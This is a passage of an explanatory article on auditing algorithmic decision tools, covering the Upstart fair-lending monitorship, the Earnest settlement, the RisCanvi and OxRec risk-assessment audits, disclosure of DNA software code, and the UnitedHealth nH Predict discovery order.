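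Without an assumption of this kind, the auditor can only calculate bounds on the gap. Between 43 and 70 of the 73 people approved in the richer neighbourhood could belong to group A, as could any number of the 27 approved in the poorer one. The gap could therefore be anything from 14 points in favour of B to 94 points in favour of A. More applicants with the same pattern would not narrow this range. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy information alone generally cannot determine the size of such a disparity. Surnames can narrow the range by making some people's race more certain, and so can a sample of applicants who volunteer their race.

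Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' race. When race was estimated from location alone, assigning each applicant to a single group overstated racial gaps in approval, while weighting understated them. At a 90% threshold, the auditor would have had to leave out 63% of the applications as too uncertain to classify.

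### How Upstart got a monitor

Upstart assesses borrowers for banks and investors using their education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, the firm would choose its tests after consulting the parties and reviewing Upstart's data (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). In a 2020 letter, the CFPB separately required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives.

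Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the income figures so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the original complaint.

Relman Colfax published four reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*. The first (April 2021) covers the law and the history of the dispute. The second (November 2021) explains how Upstart's system works. A machine-learning model predicts the chances that a borrower will default or repay early, a pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate, and the system refuses applicants whose rate would exceed the lender's maximum. Upstart supplied its list of variables and its training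 data, along with the estimates of race and sex it used in its own compliance tests. The race estimates used BISG with weighting, so if personal loans resemble the mortgages Chen and colleagues tested, the monitor may have understated the racial gap.

### The disparities

The Apple Card investigators compared people with similar credit characteristics, whereas Relman Colfax compared approval rates without adjusting for credit history. The firm reasoned that even a legitimate credit factor might have a less discriminatory substitute, and that controlling for the factor would hide the need to look for one.

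The firm treated an adverse impact ratio (one group's approval rate divided by another's) below 0.90 as a concern. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in every period tested between early 2021 and early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. For every group, the gap in interest rates was below the monitor's threshold for concern. The public reports do not give the ratios.

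A lender's maximum interest rate partly determines whether a disparity appears mainly in approvals or in prices. A lender with a low maximum rejects more high-risk applicants, while one with a high maximum approves more of them and charges them higher rates.

The monitor also checked whether any variable acted as a close proxy for race, which could amount to disparate treatment. It found no single variable that did, but it could not test the combinations of variables that the model forms internally. In a statement to National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*), Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide challenge and attributed it to decades of racial inequities, including in credit scores.

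### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the disparate impact test that the monitor applied, a model that serves a legitimate business need can still be unlawful if another model could serve that need with a smaller gap. The monitor searched for such alternatives as follows:

1. Build a close copy of Upstart's prediction model to experiment on.
2. Choose a subset of the variables and leave out the rest. Thirty variables allow more than a billion subsets, so a search program uses earlier results to decide which to try next.
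3. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns, then retrain it on the same borrowers.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy and the gaps between groups.
5. Reject models that are meaningfully less accurate or that create a new disparity for another group.
6. Retrain a promising model on Upstart's own system and run its predictions through the pricing and approval stages.

An auditor with only query access could not do this, because queries show only how the existing model behaves. Even a full copy of the model would not be enough, since each alternative must be trained on past borrowers' data and repayments. The auditor also needs the developer's help to reproduce the training, pricing and approval rules. Without that help, an alternative that looks better in isolation might make little difference to actual decisions.

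The training data had selective labels, so both the existing model and the alternatives could repeat earlier mistakes about refused applicants.

The third report (September 2022) focuses on two alternatives. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, whose definition is confidential.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
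| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at least 0.90 |
| Change in loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The last two rows assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which favours that model. Upstart would have gained from either alternative because it earns a fee on each loan, while its lenders and investors would have borne the expected loss. Model 2 performed essentially as well as the existing model at predicting default alone.

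Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The firm instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to later versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on when an alternative is accurate enough. Under the official commentary on federal lending rules at the time, the test was whether means with a less disparate impact could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well", but neither regulators nor courts had set a numerical limit.

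To estimate accuracy, the monitor divided past borrowers into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor argued that since Upstart was willing to use a model whose accuracy was that uncertain, it should accept an alternative whose average error was up to 10 points higher. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

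Upstart instead compared the two models directly on the same borrowers. An invented example shows why the two methods can disagree:

| Error in each part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 485 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 525 | 505 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative is close enough by the monitor's method. But the alternative does 5 points worse in every part, and a direct comparison leaves little doubt that it is less accurate on this data. Upstart's method is better for detecting a difference, for the same reason that paired queries are more precise than separate samples, but it does not show whether 5 points would matter to a lender.

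The monitor's method does not fully answer that question either. More test data would shrink the standard error, so a lender would have to tolerate a smaller loss of accuracy only because it had measured accuracy more precisely. Relman Colfax acknowledged that with 15 parts instead of five, its limit would be closer to 5 points. A limit based on extra defaults or lost profit would be easier to justify, although the lender would still have to decide how much loss to accept.

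The monitor tried to test whether small differences in error between models last. It trained a model like Upstart's and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the first model's on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences may not last, but the monitor had chosen the alternative's variables using data that included the 2019 loans, which may have affected the result.

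In the fourth report (March 2024), the monitor warned that lenders insisting on equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative model. Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score slightly worse. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It also said its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified.

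The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) announced the end of the monitoring with this dispute unresolved. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90, but it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost. The monitor, Relman Colfax, said that protecting Upstart's confidential information made the testing much slower and more laborious than a company's internal tests.

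### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts attorney general (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The law firm Frost Brown Todd described the case as an example of states acting after the federal government had scaled back enforcement.

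The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the terms and allegations. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

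Some of the allegations came from evidence that queries could not have provided. In internal messages, loan officers discussed their own biases and expressed uncertainty about whether to approve some applications. When staff refused an applicant for a reason that wasn't in a drop-down menu, they chose another reason that was, so some applicants received a false explanation.

Earnest denied the allegations and settled without a court ruling. The document gives no approval rates or estimates of the college variable's effect, so outsiders cannot judge how large the alleged disparity was.

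The settlement requires Earnest to keep the kind of evidence an auditor would need. The company must test its lending models every year and record each model's training data, learning method, settings and dates of use. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the prediction, the decision and any later repayment history. The attorney general can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers to check whether Earnest is complying.

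## RisCanvi and OxRec: one tool audited twice, another opened by inspectors

Prison and probation services in Europe also score people for their risk of reoffending. In Catalonia, one organisation audited the prison tool RisCanvi from outside, and another audited it using the justice department's files. Press reports made the two audits' conclusions sound contradictory. In the Netherlands, inspectors found defects in the probation service's OxRec software by reading its code.

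### How RisCanvi scores a prisoner

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. According to Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the second of the two audits, the tool estimates five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence (for example by not returning from leave), reoffending of any kind, and violent reoffending. A screening version uses ten factors and rates each risk high or low. The full version uses 43 factors and adds a medium level. Staff complete the full version if the screening rates any risk as high, and they skip the screening for some prisoners, such as those convicted of violent offences.

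For three of the risks, RisCanvi adds up points that experts chose. In the screening for violence in prison, a prisoner who is serving a sentence starts at −3. A history of violence, bad conduct in prison, and drug or alcohol problems add 3 points each, and a lack of money adds 2. The threshold for high risk is 5 points. A sentenced prisoner with a history of violence and bad conduct therefore scores 3, which is low, but the same prisoner without money scores 5, which is high. An auditor who has the formula can see how much poverty raises a score, which the researchers who studied COMPAS could not determine.

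Singh and Castillo explain that the risk levels support staff evaluations, which judges consider when a prisoner asks for parole. Staff can lower a score if they give reasons. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 press report that prosecutors still used the original high scores to oppose release.

### The audit from outside

Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, worked without the formula. It calls *Automating (In)Justice*, produced with the organisation Irídia, an adversarial audit, meaning one that does not depend on the tool owner's cooperation. Women in AI, a partner in the same project, reports in *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* that the audit combined ethnographic research, such as interviews, with a comparison of data. It lists bias in the risk classifications among the main findings and connects it with static factors, which a prisoner cannot change.

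Interviews can show how prisoners and staff experience a tool, which a data file cannot. Eticas's data analysis used records from 2015, probably from a file that the justice department's research centre has opened to researchers. That file covers 3,562 people released in 2015 and follows them until 2020.

RisCanvi's designer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, objected that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. He told Euronews (2024) that in 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending, and that he believed this change had reduced the number of prisoners wrongly classified as reoffenders.

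Dribia's history of the tool only partly supports this objection. A 2017 revision added the score for general reoffending and replaced the formula for breach of sentence. Prisons began using both in June 2019, so findings from 2015 cannot apply to them. However, the scores for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm still use the points set in 2010 and the cut-offs set in 2011. The objection does not apply to those scores, although the prison population may have changed.

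### The audit with the department's files

Dribia, a Spanish data firm, worked on its audit in late 2022 and again from June to October 2023. The justice department published the result as *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (Departament de Justícia, Drets i Memòria, 2024). The project team included three people from the department's prison administration, although all three authors came from Dribia.

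Dribia had two datasets. The larger one contained 220,672 assessments of 44,605 prisoners between 2010 and 2021, along with records of incidents in prison. Dribia could use it to check whether a prisoner harmed themselves, was violent or broke the terms of their sentence within six months of an assessment. To study reoffending after release, Dribia used the smaller dataset, an extended version of the research centre's file on people released in 2015. Euronews reported that Dribia had data from 2015 to 2020, which describes only the smaller dataset.

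Dribia therefore relied on releases from 2015, as Eticas had. Unlike Eticas, it was able to rebuild the current formulas and calculate the scores they would have given the people released that year. An auditor with only old scores has to wait years for outcomes under a new version, but having the formula lets an auditor test that version on people whose outcomes are already known.

The department did not give Dribia the code until the second phase of the project. The code differed from the documentation. In the screening for breaking a sentence, the documented cut-off was 3.20, but the installed software used 0.97. The code itself was undocumented, and the department depended on one consultant at an outside supplier to explain or change it. Dribia's reconstructed formulas gave different risk levels from the stored ones in 0.3% to 8% of assessments, depending on the formula. Dribia could not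 trace the cause because there was no test system in which to run the real software step by step.

The tool ranked people by risk moderately well, with the full version reaching an AUROC of 0.65 for general reoffending and 0.68 for violent reoffending. But the cut-offs were strict, so the full version rated only 19% of the people who later reoffended as high risk, along with 6% of those who did not. The screening for breaking a sentence flagged none of the prisoners who later did so.

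### What "no serious bias" covers

In its summary, Dribia reports no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, apart from some listed exceptions. Euronews reported this as a finding about RisCanvi as a whole. Singh and Castillo cite the same audit for "significant false positive rate disparities between nationals and foreigners". Both descriptions have a basis in the report, because Dribia found large gaps but did not count all of them as discrimination.

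Dribia divided the error rate for each group it considered protected (women, foreigners and people under 30) by the rate for everyone else. It accepted ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and defined discriminatory bias as a significantly higher error rate for the protected group. It compared false positives for the full version, because a wrong high rating can lead to restrictions, and false negatives for the screening, because a prisoner wrongly rated low on every risk may never get a full assessment.

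| Version and risk | Error compared | Foreigners' rate divided by Spaniards' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full, general reoffending | Wrongly rated high | 0.56 |
| Full, self-harm | Wrongly rated high | 0.50 |
| Full, breaking a sentence | Wrongly rated high | 0.72 |
| Screening, general reoffending | Wrongly rated low | 1.90 |
| Screening, violent reoffending | Wrongly rated low | 1.25 |

Among people who did not reoffend, the full version wrongly rated Spaniards as high risk about 1.8 times as often as foreigners. Singh and Castillo mention this kind of gap but do not say that it disadvantages Spaniards. Dribia's definition leaves it out for the same reason. The screening missed foreign reoffenders almost twice as often as Spanish ones. Both gaps would arise if the tool tended to underrate foreigners' risk compared with Spaniards', which would generally help a foreign prisoner who wants parole.

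By contrast, a prisoner whose risk of self-harm is underrated can be left without help. The screening missed self-harm cases among women 1.34 times as often as among men, and among people under 30 about 1.27 times as often as among older prisoners. These gaps disadvantage the protected groups, and Dribia lists them as an exception to its main finding.

The report therefore doesn't support a general claim that RisCanvi is free of serious bias. It also doesn't compare how often the full version misses reoffenders in each group. Its figures on general reoffending are imprecise because Dribia had full assessments for only 2,251 of the people released in 2015, and its error rates imply that the tool wrongly rated roughly 100 of them as high risk. The ratio of 0.56 comes from dividing this small group between Spaniards and foreigners, and Dribia gives no margin of error.

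### Reoffending reconstructed from legal rules

Singh and Castillo built a much larger set of outcomes from 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They defined reoffending as a return to prison for an offence committed within five years of release, which avoids the COMPAS audits' practice of treating every arrest as an offence.

Prison records do not directly show whether someone reoffended. Courts can take years to reach a verdict, so a person may leave prison and later return for something they did before their first sentence, which is not reoffending. Officials in Catalonia had been applying the legal rules case by case, which was slow and left RisCanvi without up-to-date training data.

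The researchers turned the rules into a program. For each release, it goes through the person's other court cases. If a case ended in a conviction, the program finds the earliest offence in that case committed after the release. If the person was detained before a verdict, it uses the date of detention. If the earliest of these dates falls within five years of release, the program labels the person a reoffender.

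Researchers at the justice department checked random samples of the labels and explained each mistake. Singh and Castillo revised the rules until the two sides agreed on every case. The final program reproduced all the official labels for releases from 2010 to 2015, so it applies the official definition correctly, but that definition misses offences that never lead to prison. Under the rule on detention, some people may also count as reoffenders before a court has convicted them.

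By this measure, 42% of foreigners and 37% of Spaniards reoffended. The rate was 50% for people under 30 and 36% for older people.

### Other models for the same prisoners

Singh and Castillo used these outcomes to look for better models, much as Upstart's monitor had searched for less discriminatory ones. Their basic model is a scorecard that assigns whole-number points to the same 43 factors. They required that progress in a factor such as education never raise a prisoner's score, which RisCanvi does not guarantee. They then found 78 other scorecards that were almost as accurate but had smaller gaps in error rates between groups.

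These scorecards often weighted the factors very differently, yet two chosen at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. For about 30% of people, most of them close to the cut-off, at least one scorecard gave a different prediction from the others. The researchers proposed giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 scorecards, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

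The models were tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The models included CatBoost, a more complex method that Dribia had recommended to replace RisCanvi.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Basic scorecard | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 47% | 43% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 84% | 12% | 17% | 31% |
| Largest gap between groups in false positive rate | 7.5 points | 11.4 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
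| Largest gap between groups in false negative rate | 15.0 points | 5.4 points | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The simple scorecard did about as well as CatBoost, so the results give little reason to prefer the more complex model. The comparison with RisCanvi is harder to judge. Of roughly 545 people who reoffended, RisCanvi flagged about 85, while the lowest-score method, the proposed replacement, flagged about 375. But the lowest-score method also wrongly flagged about 370 people, compared with about 70 for RisCanvi, so it is more than five times as likely to flag a prisoner who would not reoffend.

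Part of this difference arises because the department set high cut-offs for RisCanvi, so the tool flags few people. Lowering them could catch more reoffenders. In Dribia's data, counting medium ratings as flags cut the full version's false negative rate for general reoffending from 81% to 63% but raised the false positive rate from 6% to 17%. Singh and Castillo do not report AUROC or compare the models at equal false positive rates, so their table does not show how much better the new models rank people.

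The small gaps between groups could partly be luck. For the lowest-score method, the largest gap in false positive rates was 0.5 percentage points in the test data but 14.2 points in the training data. In a group with 100 people who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Singh and Castillo note that they tested only the predictions, not whether staff would make better decisions with the new scores.

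### Three errors in the installed OxRec

OxRec estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The three Dutch probation organisations have used it since 2018, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. They include the result in their reports to prosecutors and courts.

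The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which oversees the service, examined it between January and October 2025 in its first investigation of algorithms. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* draws on the source code, the software's design documents and version history, training material, usage figures, and interviews with managers, technical staff and five probation officers. The inspectors found three errors in the code:

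1. The software had swapped the formulas for people who had been in prison and people who had not. It therefore rated the first group too low and the second too high.
2. It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there at all.
3. It used the wrong weight for drug problems when it predicted general reoffending, 0.512 instead of 0.571, so it underestimated the risk for people with such problems.

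The first two errors cancelled out for people with short prison stays. The software put them in the wrong group and then used the wrong formula for that group, which happened to be the right one for them. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The version history showed that all three errors had been there from the start. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck published an article criticizing the tool's choice of variables, which readers can see in the published formula, but the swap existed only in the service's own software.

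Someone with access to the software could have found the problem without reading the code, by entering details for an invented person and comparing the result with the published formula. A defence lawyer who knew all of a client's answers could in principle have made the same comparison, because the probation reports state the predicted percentage. The service itself did not have adequate software tests to catch the errors.

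A study of 15,401 people had validated OxRec for the Netherlands before the Dutch probation service adopted it. OxRec's AUROC was 0.68 in that study, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The study tested the published formula, so its result does not apply to the software that probation officers used. The service also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the original developers. For example, people in the Swedish data counted as employed only if they had paid work, whereas the Dutch service also counted volunteering and caring for children.

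### What the 21% counts

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They scored each combination twice, once with the correct formula and once the way the service's software did.

| Risk category from the service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
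| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The inspectors' estimate of about 21%, from the first column, is a share of possible combinations, with each counted once. Some combinations are more common among real people than others. Suppose an error changes the category for 30% of combinations that describe people who have been in prison and for 10% of the rest. If half of the combinations fall in each group, the simulation gives 20%. If four in five real cases concern people who have not been in prison, the true share is 14%.

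The same problem affects the direction of the errors. In the simulation, the general risk was too low in 75% of combinations. But three of OxRec's four categories for time in prison are six months or longer, so most combinations involve long stays, for which the swapped formulas understated the risk. Overestimates may be more common among the service's actual cases, which include suspects who have never been in prison. The inspectors did not determine which real cases had received a wrong category, which would have required running the correct formula on real people's stored answers.

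The 21% also includes the effect of two variables in the original formula that the service deliberately left out: severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and migration background. The Dutch version treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, which makes the score too low for people who have it. The service removed the question about migration background because using ethnicity directly would conflict with the Dutch constitution. Instead, the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for that variable, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. The service therefore could not lawfully have used the version that the inspectors treated as correct, and the report does not show how much of the 21% would remain if only the three coding errors were fixed.

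### Neighbourhood and income

Van Dijck argued in 2020 that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister told parliament that the score reflected social and economic status. According to the inspectors, neither explained why the score could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

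The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its guidelines let a public body use such a variable only under strict conditions, including showing that it makes the predictions substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had never compared OxRec with a version that lacked the two variables. It had also defended the tool by saying that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. An effect that small suggests that any discrimination through the variable is limited, but it also makes it hard to show that the variable substantially improves the predictions.

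The inspectors concluded that the current use of both variables was prohibited, based on the legal guidelines and the missing justification. They did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores or more false positives, so they did not establish a gap in outcomes like those in the RisCanvi audits.

### From the score to the sentence

The inspectors did not study whether the wrong scores affected advice or sentences. They found that officers' final risk ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. This does not show that officers followed the tool, because they might have reached the same ratings without it.

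Other evidence suggests that the tool had some influence. The software showed officers the score immediately before they entered their own judgement. A training podcast told officers that their judgement alone was as reliable as a coin toss. Some of the five officers interviewed said that OxRec could be decisive when they were in doubt, while others stressed that they could depart from it. The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mentioned an OxRec result, but a mention does not show that the score changed the sentence. A researcher could estimate the effect by recalculating the scores in old cases and comparing the advice and sentences for similar people whom the errors had placed in different categories.

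The inspectors told the service about their first findings in July 2025, and it began to correct the software. They wrote in their report that the service should logically suspend OxRec if it could not fix the errors quickly. The service had warned that suspending OxRec would seriously disrupt its work, an effect the inspectors had not studied.

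## DNA software and an insurer's care predictions: access ordered by courts

The Dutch inspectors could read OxRec's code because they oversee the probation service. Defendants and patients have no such power, but they can ask a judge to order disclosure. Defendants in New York and New Jersey did this for software that interprets DNA, and policyholders did it for a tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth.

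### Two explanations of one DNA sample

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a set of locations called loci. At each locus, a person has two variants, one from each parent. A swab from a gun may contain traces from several people, with some variants missing and others added by contamination. For such mixtures, probabilistic genotyping software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the defendant contributed to the sample divided by the probability of the data if he did not.

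Suppose a swab contains DNA from two people and has four different variants at one locus, each accounting for 10% of the copies in the population. The defendant has two of the four. If he contributed, the other person must have the remaining two, which is true of 2% of people (2 × 0.1 × 0.1). If he did not contribute, two unknown people must have all four between them, which is true of 0.24% of pairs (24 × 0.1⁴). The likelihood ratio is 2 ÷ 0.24, or about 8. Three such loci together give a ratio of about 580. With real samples, the software must also allow for missing variants and contamination, and an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed.

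If, before the test, the defendant was one of 10,000 people equally likely to have left the DNA, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that he left it to only about 9%. The ratio does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to one that he left it.

In a real case, nobody knows for certain who touched the gun, so laboratories validate the software on mixtures they prepare from known people's DNA. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) explains that even these mixtures have no true likelihood ratio to compare with the software's result, because the ratio depends on the model. A tester can check that the ratio is above 1 for people who contributed DNA and below 1 for people who did not, but cannot check whether a ratio of 580 should have been 58.

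### New York City's own program

New York City's medical examiner's office developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and 2017. For years the office refused to let defence experts read the source code, even under a confidentiality order. In July 2016, a federal judge ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the code was relevant and issued a protective order, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

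The defence experts found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory had taken FST offline soon after its launch in April 2011 and changed it before bringing it back in June. The function adds up the frequencies of the variants found at each locus, and drops the locus if the total reaches 97% in any of four population groups. This can remove evidence that favours the defendant. If the other loci give a ratio of 50 and the dropped locus would have given 0.01, FST reports 50 instead of 0.5.

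The laboratory's validation study did not reveal the function because the laboratory added it afterwards. As with OxRec, the version in use differed from the one researchers had validated. In 2017 an assistant director of the laboratory swore that the change had not affected the program's methodology and that the laboratory therefore did not have to report it to the state commission that had approved FST.

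Matthews and colleagues, who include defence experts and lawyers, ran FST with and without the function on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of them. In 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, it changed the laboratory's verbal label for the strength of the evidence (such as "moderate" or "strong").

They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, making 28,000 comparisons. The function created five new false inclusions, which are results that wrongly point to a non-contributor, but their table shows that it also removed five, so the total was 23 with or without it. The paper concludes that the function skewed results against innocent people, based on all four ratios that FST calculates for each comparison. The laboratory reported only the lowest ratio, for which 73 labels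 moved towards exclusion and 43 towards inclusion. The code review revealed an undisclosed change that affected almost a quarter of the mixtures, but this test does not show that it led to more false inclusions overall.

The judge lifted the protective order in 2017 at ProPublica's request. By then the laboratory had replaced FST, but its lawyer wrote that it would continue to defend the program, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

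### The code behind TrueAllele

In 2017 police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA on the guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask. The defence asked for the program's source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, about whether TrueAllele was reliable enough for court.

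Cybergenetics offered an inspection on terms that the defence rejected. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a state appeals court decision, includes both sides' proposals.

| | Company's first offer | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of inspection | At a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video | On a separate computer supplied by the company |
| Notes | Handwritten, and handed to the company afterwards | Inspection notes and screenshots of relevant code |
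| Tools | No internet, phone or storage device | Any necessary software |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1,000,000 fine and other liability | Civil and criminal sanctions |
| Experts with competing products | Barred | Barred |

The company later let the defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, keep the notes but retained most of the other terms. Adams objected that he would be unable to run the code or email specialists in other fields, such as biology and statistics.

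The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the appeals court reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need can see the source code of such novel software under a protective order, along with test records, bug reports and change logs. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, and how to protect the company's secrets. The appeals court also said the protective order must have "teeth", such as suspension of a lawyer's licence or prosecution for contempt, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*.

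### Testing the program or reading it

Perlin argued that the defence did not need the code because more than 30 validation studies and publications were available and outsiders could test TrueAllele online. He also said that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. New Jersey's attorney general agreed that the defence did not need the code.

Testing the program shows how often it gives a wrong result on realistic mixtures, which reading its code cannot show. The experts who read FST's code found the hidden function, but Matthews and colleagues had to run the program to measure its effect.

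The tests of TrueAllele had weaknesses. Two computer scientists told the court that 35 of the 36 studies the state produced involved law enforcement agencies or current or former company employees. They also said that a program can handle every tested sample correctly and still fail on others. The group Upturn pointed out that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than any of the studies. A reviewer with the change logs could start with the parts that had changed, which should take far less than eight and a half years.

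The court also cited errors that it said analysts had found in STRmix, a competing program, after its developers had to disclose their code. STRmix (2021) replied that the outside groups' briefs contained some incorrect information about its software. FST is the clearer example because its code is public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

### Audits that comply with a weak standard

Each laboratory has to test the software itself before using it in casework. In 2020 a US forensic standards body published a standard for these tests, ASB 018. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared the standard with the five test reports they found in a public repository, all on STRmix. The reports came from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland and dated from 2016 to 2024. Only the Maryland laboratory claimed to follow the standard, and three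 of the reports were finished before it existed.

The researchers read each requirement as permissively as its wording allowed and found that all five reports could count as compliant. Yet no report used the errors it found to limit the kinds of DNA sample the laboratory should analyse. Some federal courts have excluded results when a sample fell outside the range that a laboratory had validated, but a defendant can't make that argument if the laboratory sets no range.

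The standard tells laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but it does not specify what results are acceptable. A laboratory can therefore test the program under easier conditions than its staff will face and still comply. For example, two of the reports measured errors using the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case does not know. In one of New York's tests, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.

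Sample sizes also varied, because the standard requires "sufficient" studies without giving a number. To test how well STRmix included contributors and excluded others, New York used 40 five-person mixtures and Maryland used 17. Even if a program handled all 17 correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could still be as high as about 16%. Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and described the program as performing "as expected". Maryland's report did not define unacceptable rates in advance.

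Five reports are a small share of the total, since STRmix's developers say 91 US laboratories use it. The study shows what the standard permits but doesn't measure how often laboratories test poorly. An official assessor might also read the standard more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers, including Adams, often testify about such software.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

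In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over coverage of care after hospital stays. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. The families allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. The program, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

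UnitedHealth denies the allegations and calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise". The judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

That question determined what the plaintiffs could see. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the court required UnitedHealth to disclose:

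- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- the names of its developers and of the company's AI Review Board, with the board's records on the program
- records of government investigations into the company's use of AI for these claims
- projected savings, and performance and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care
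- the names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients

The court did not order disclosure of the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how staff used the predictions but be unable to test their accuracy.

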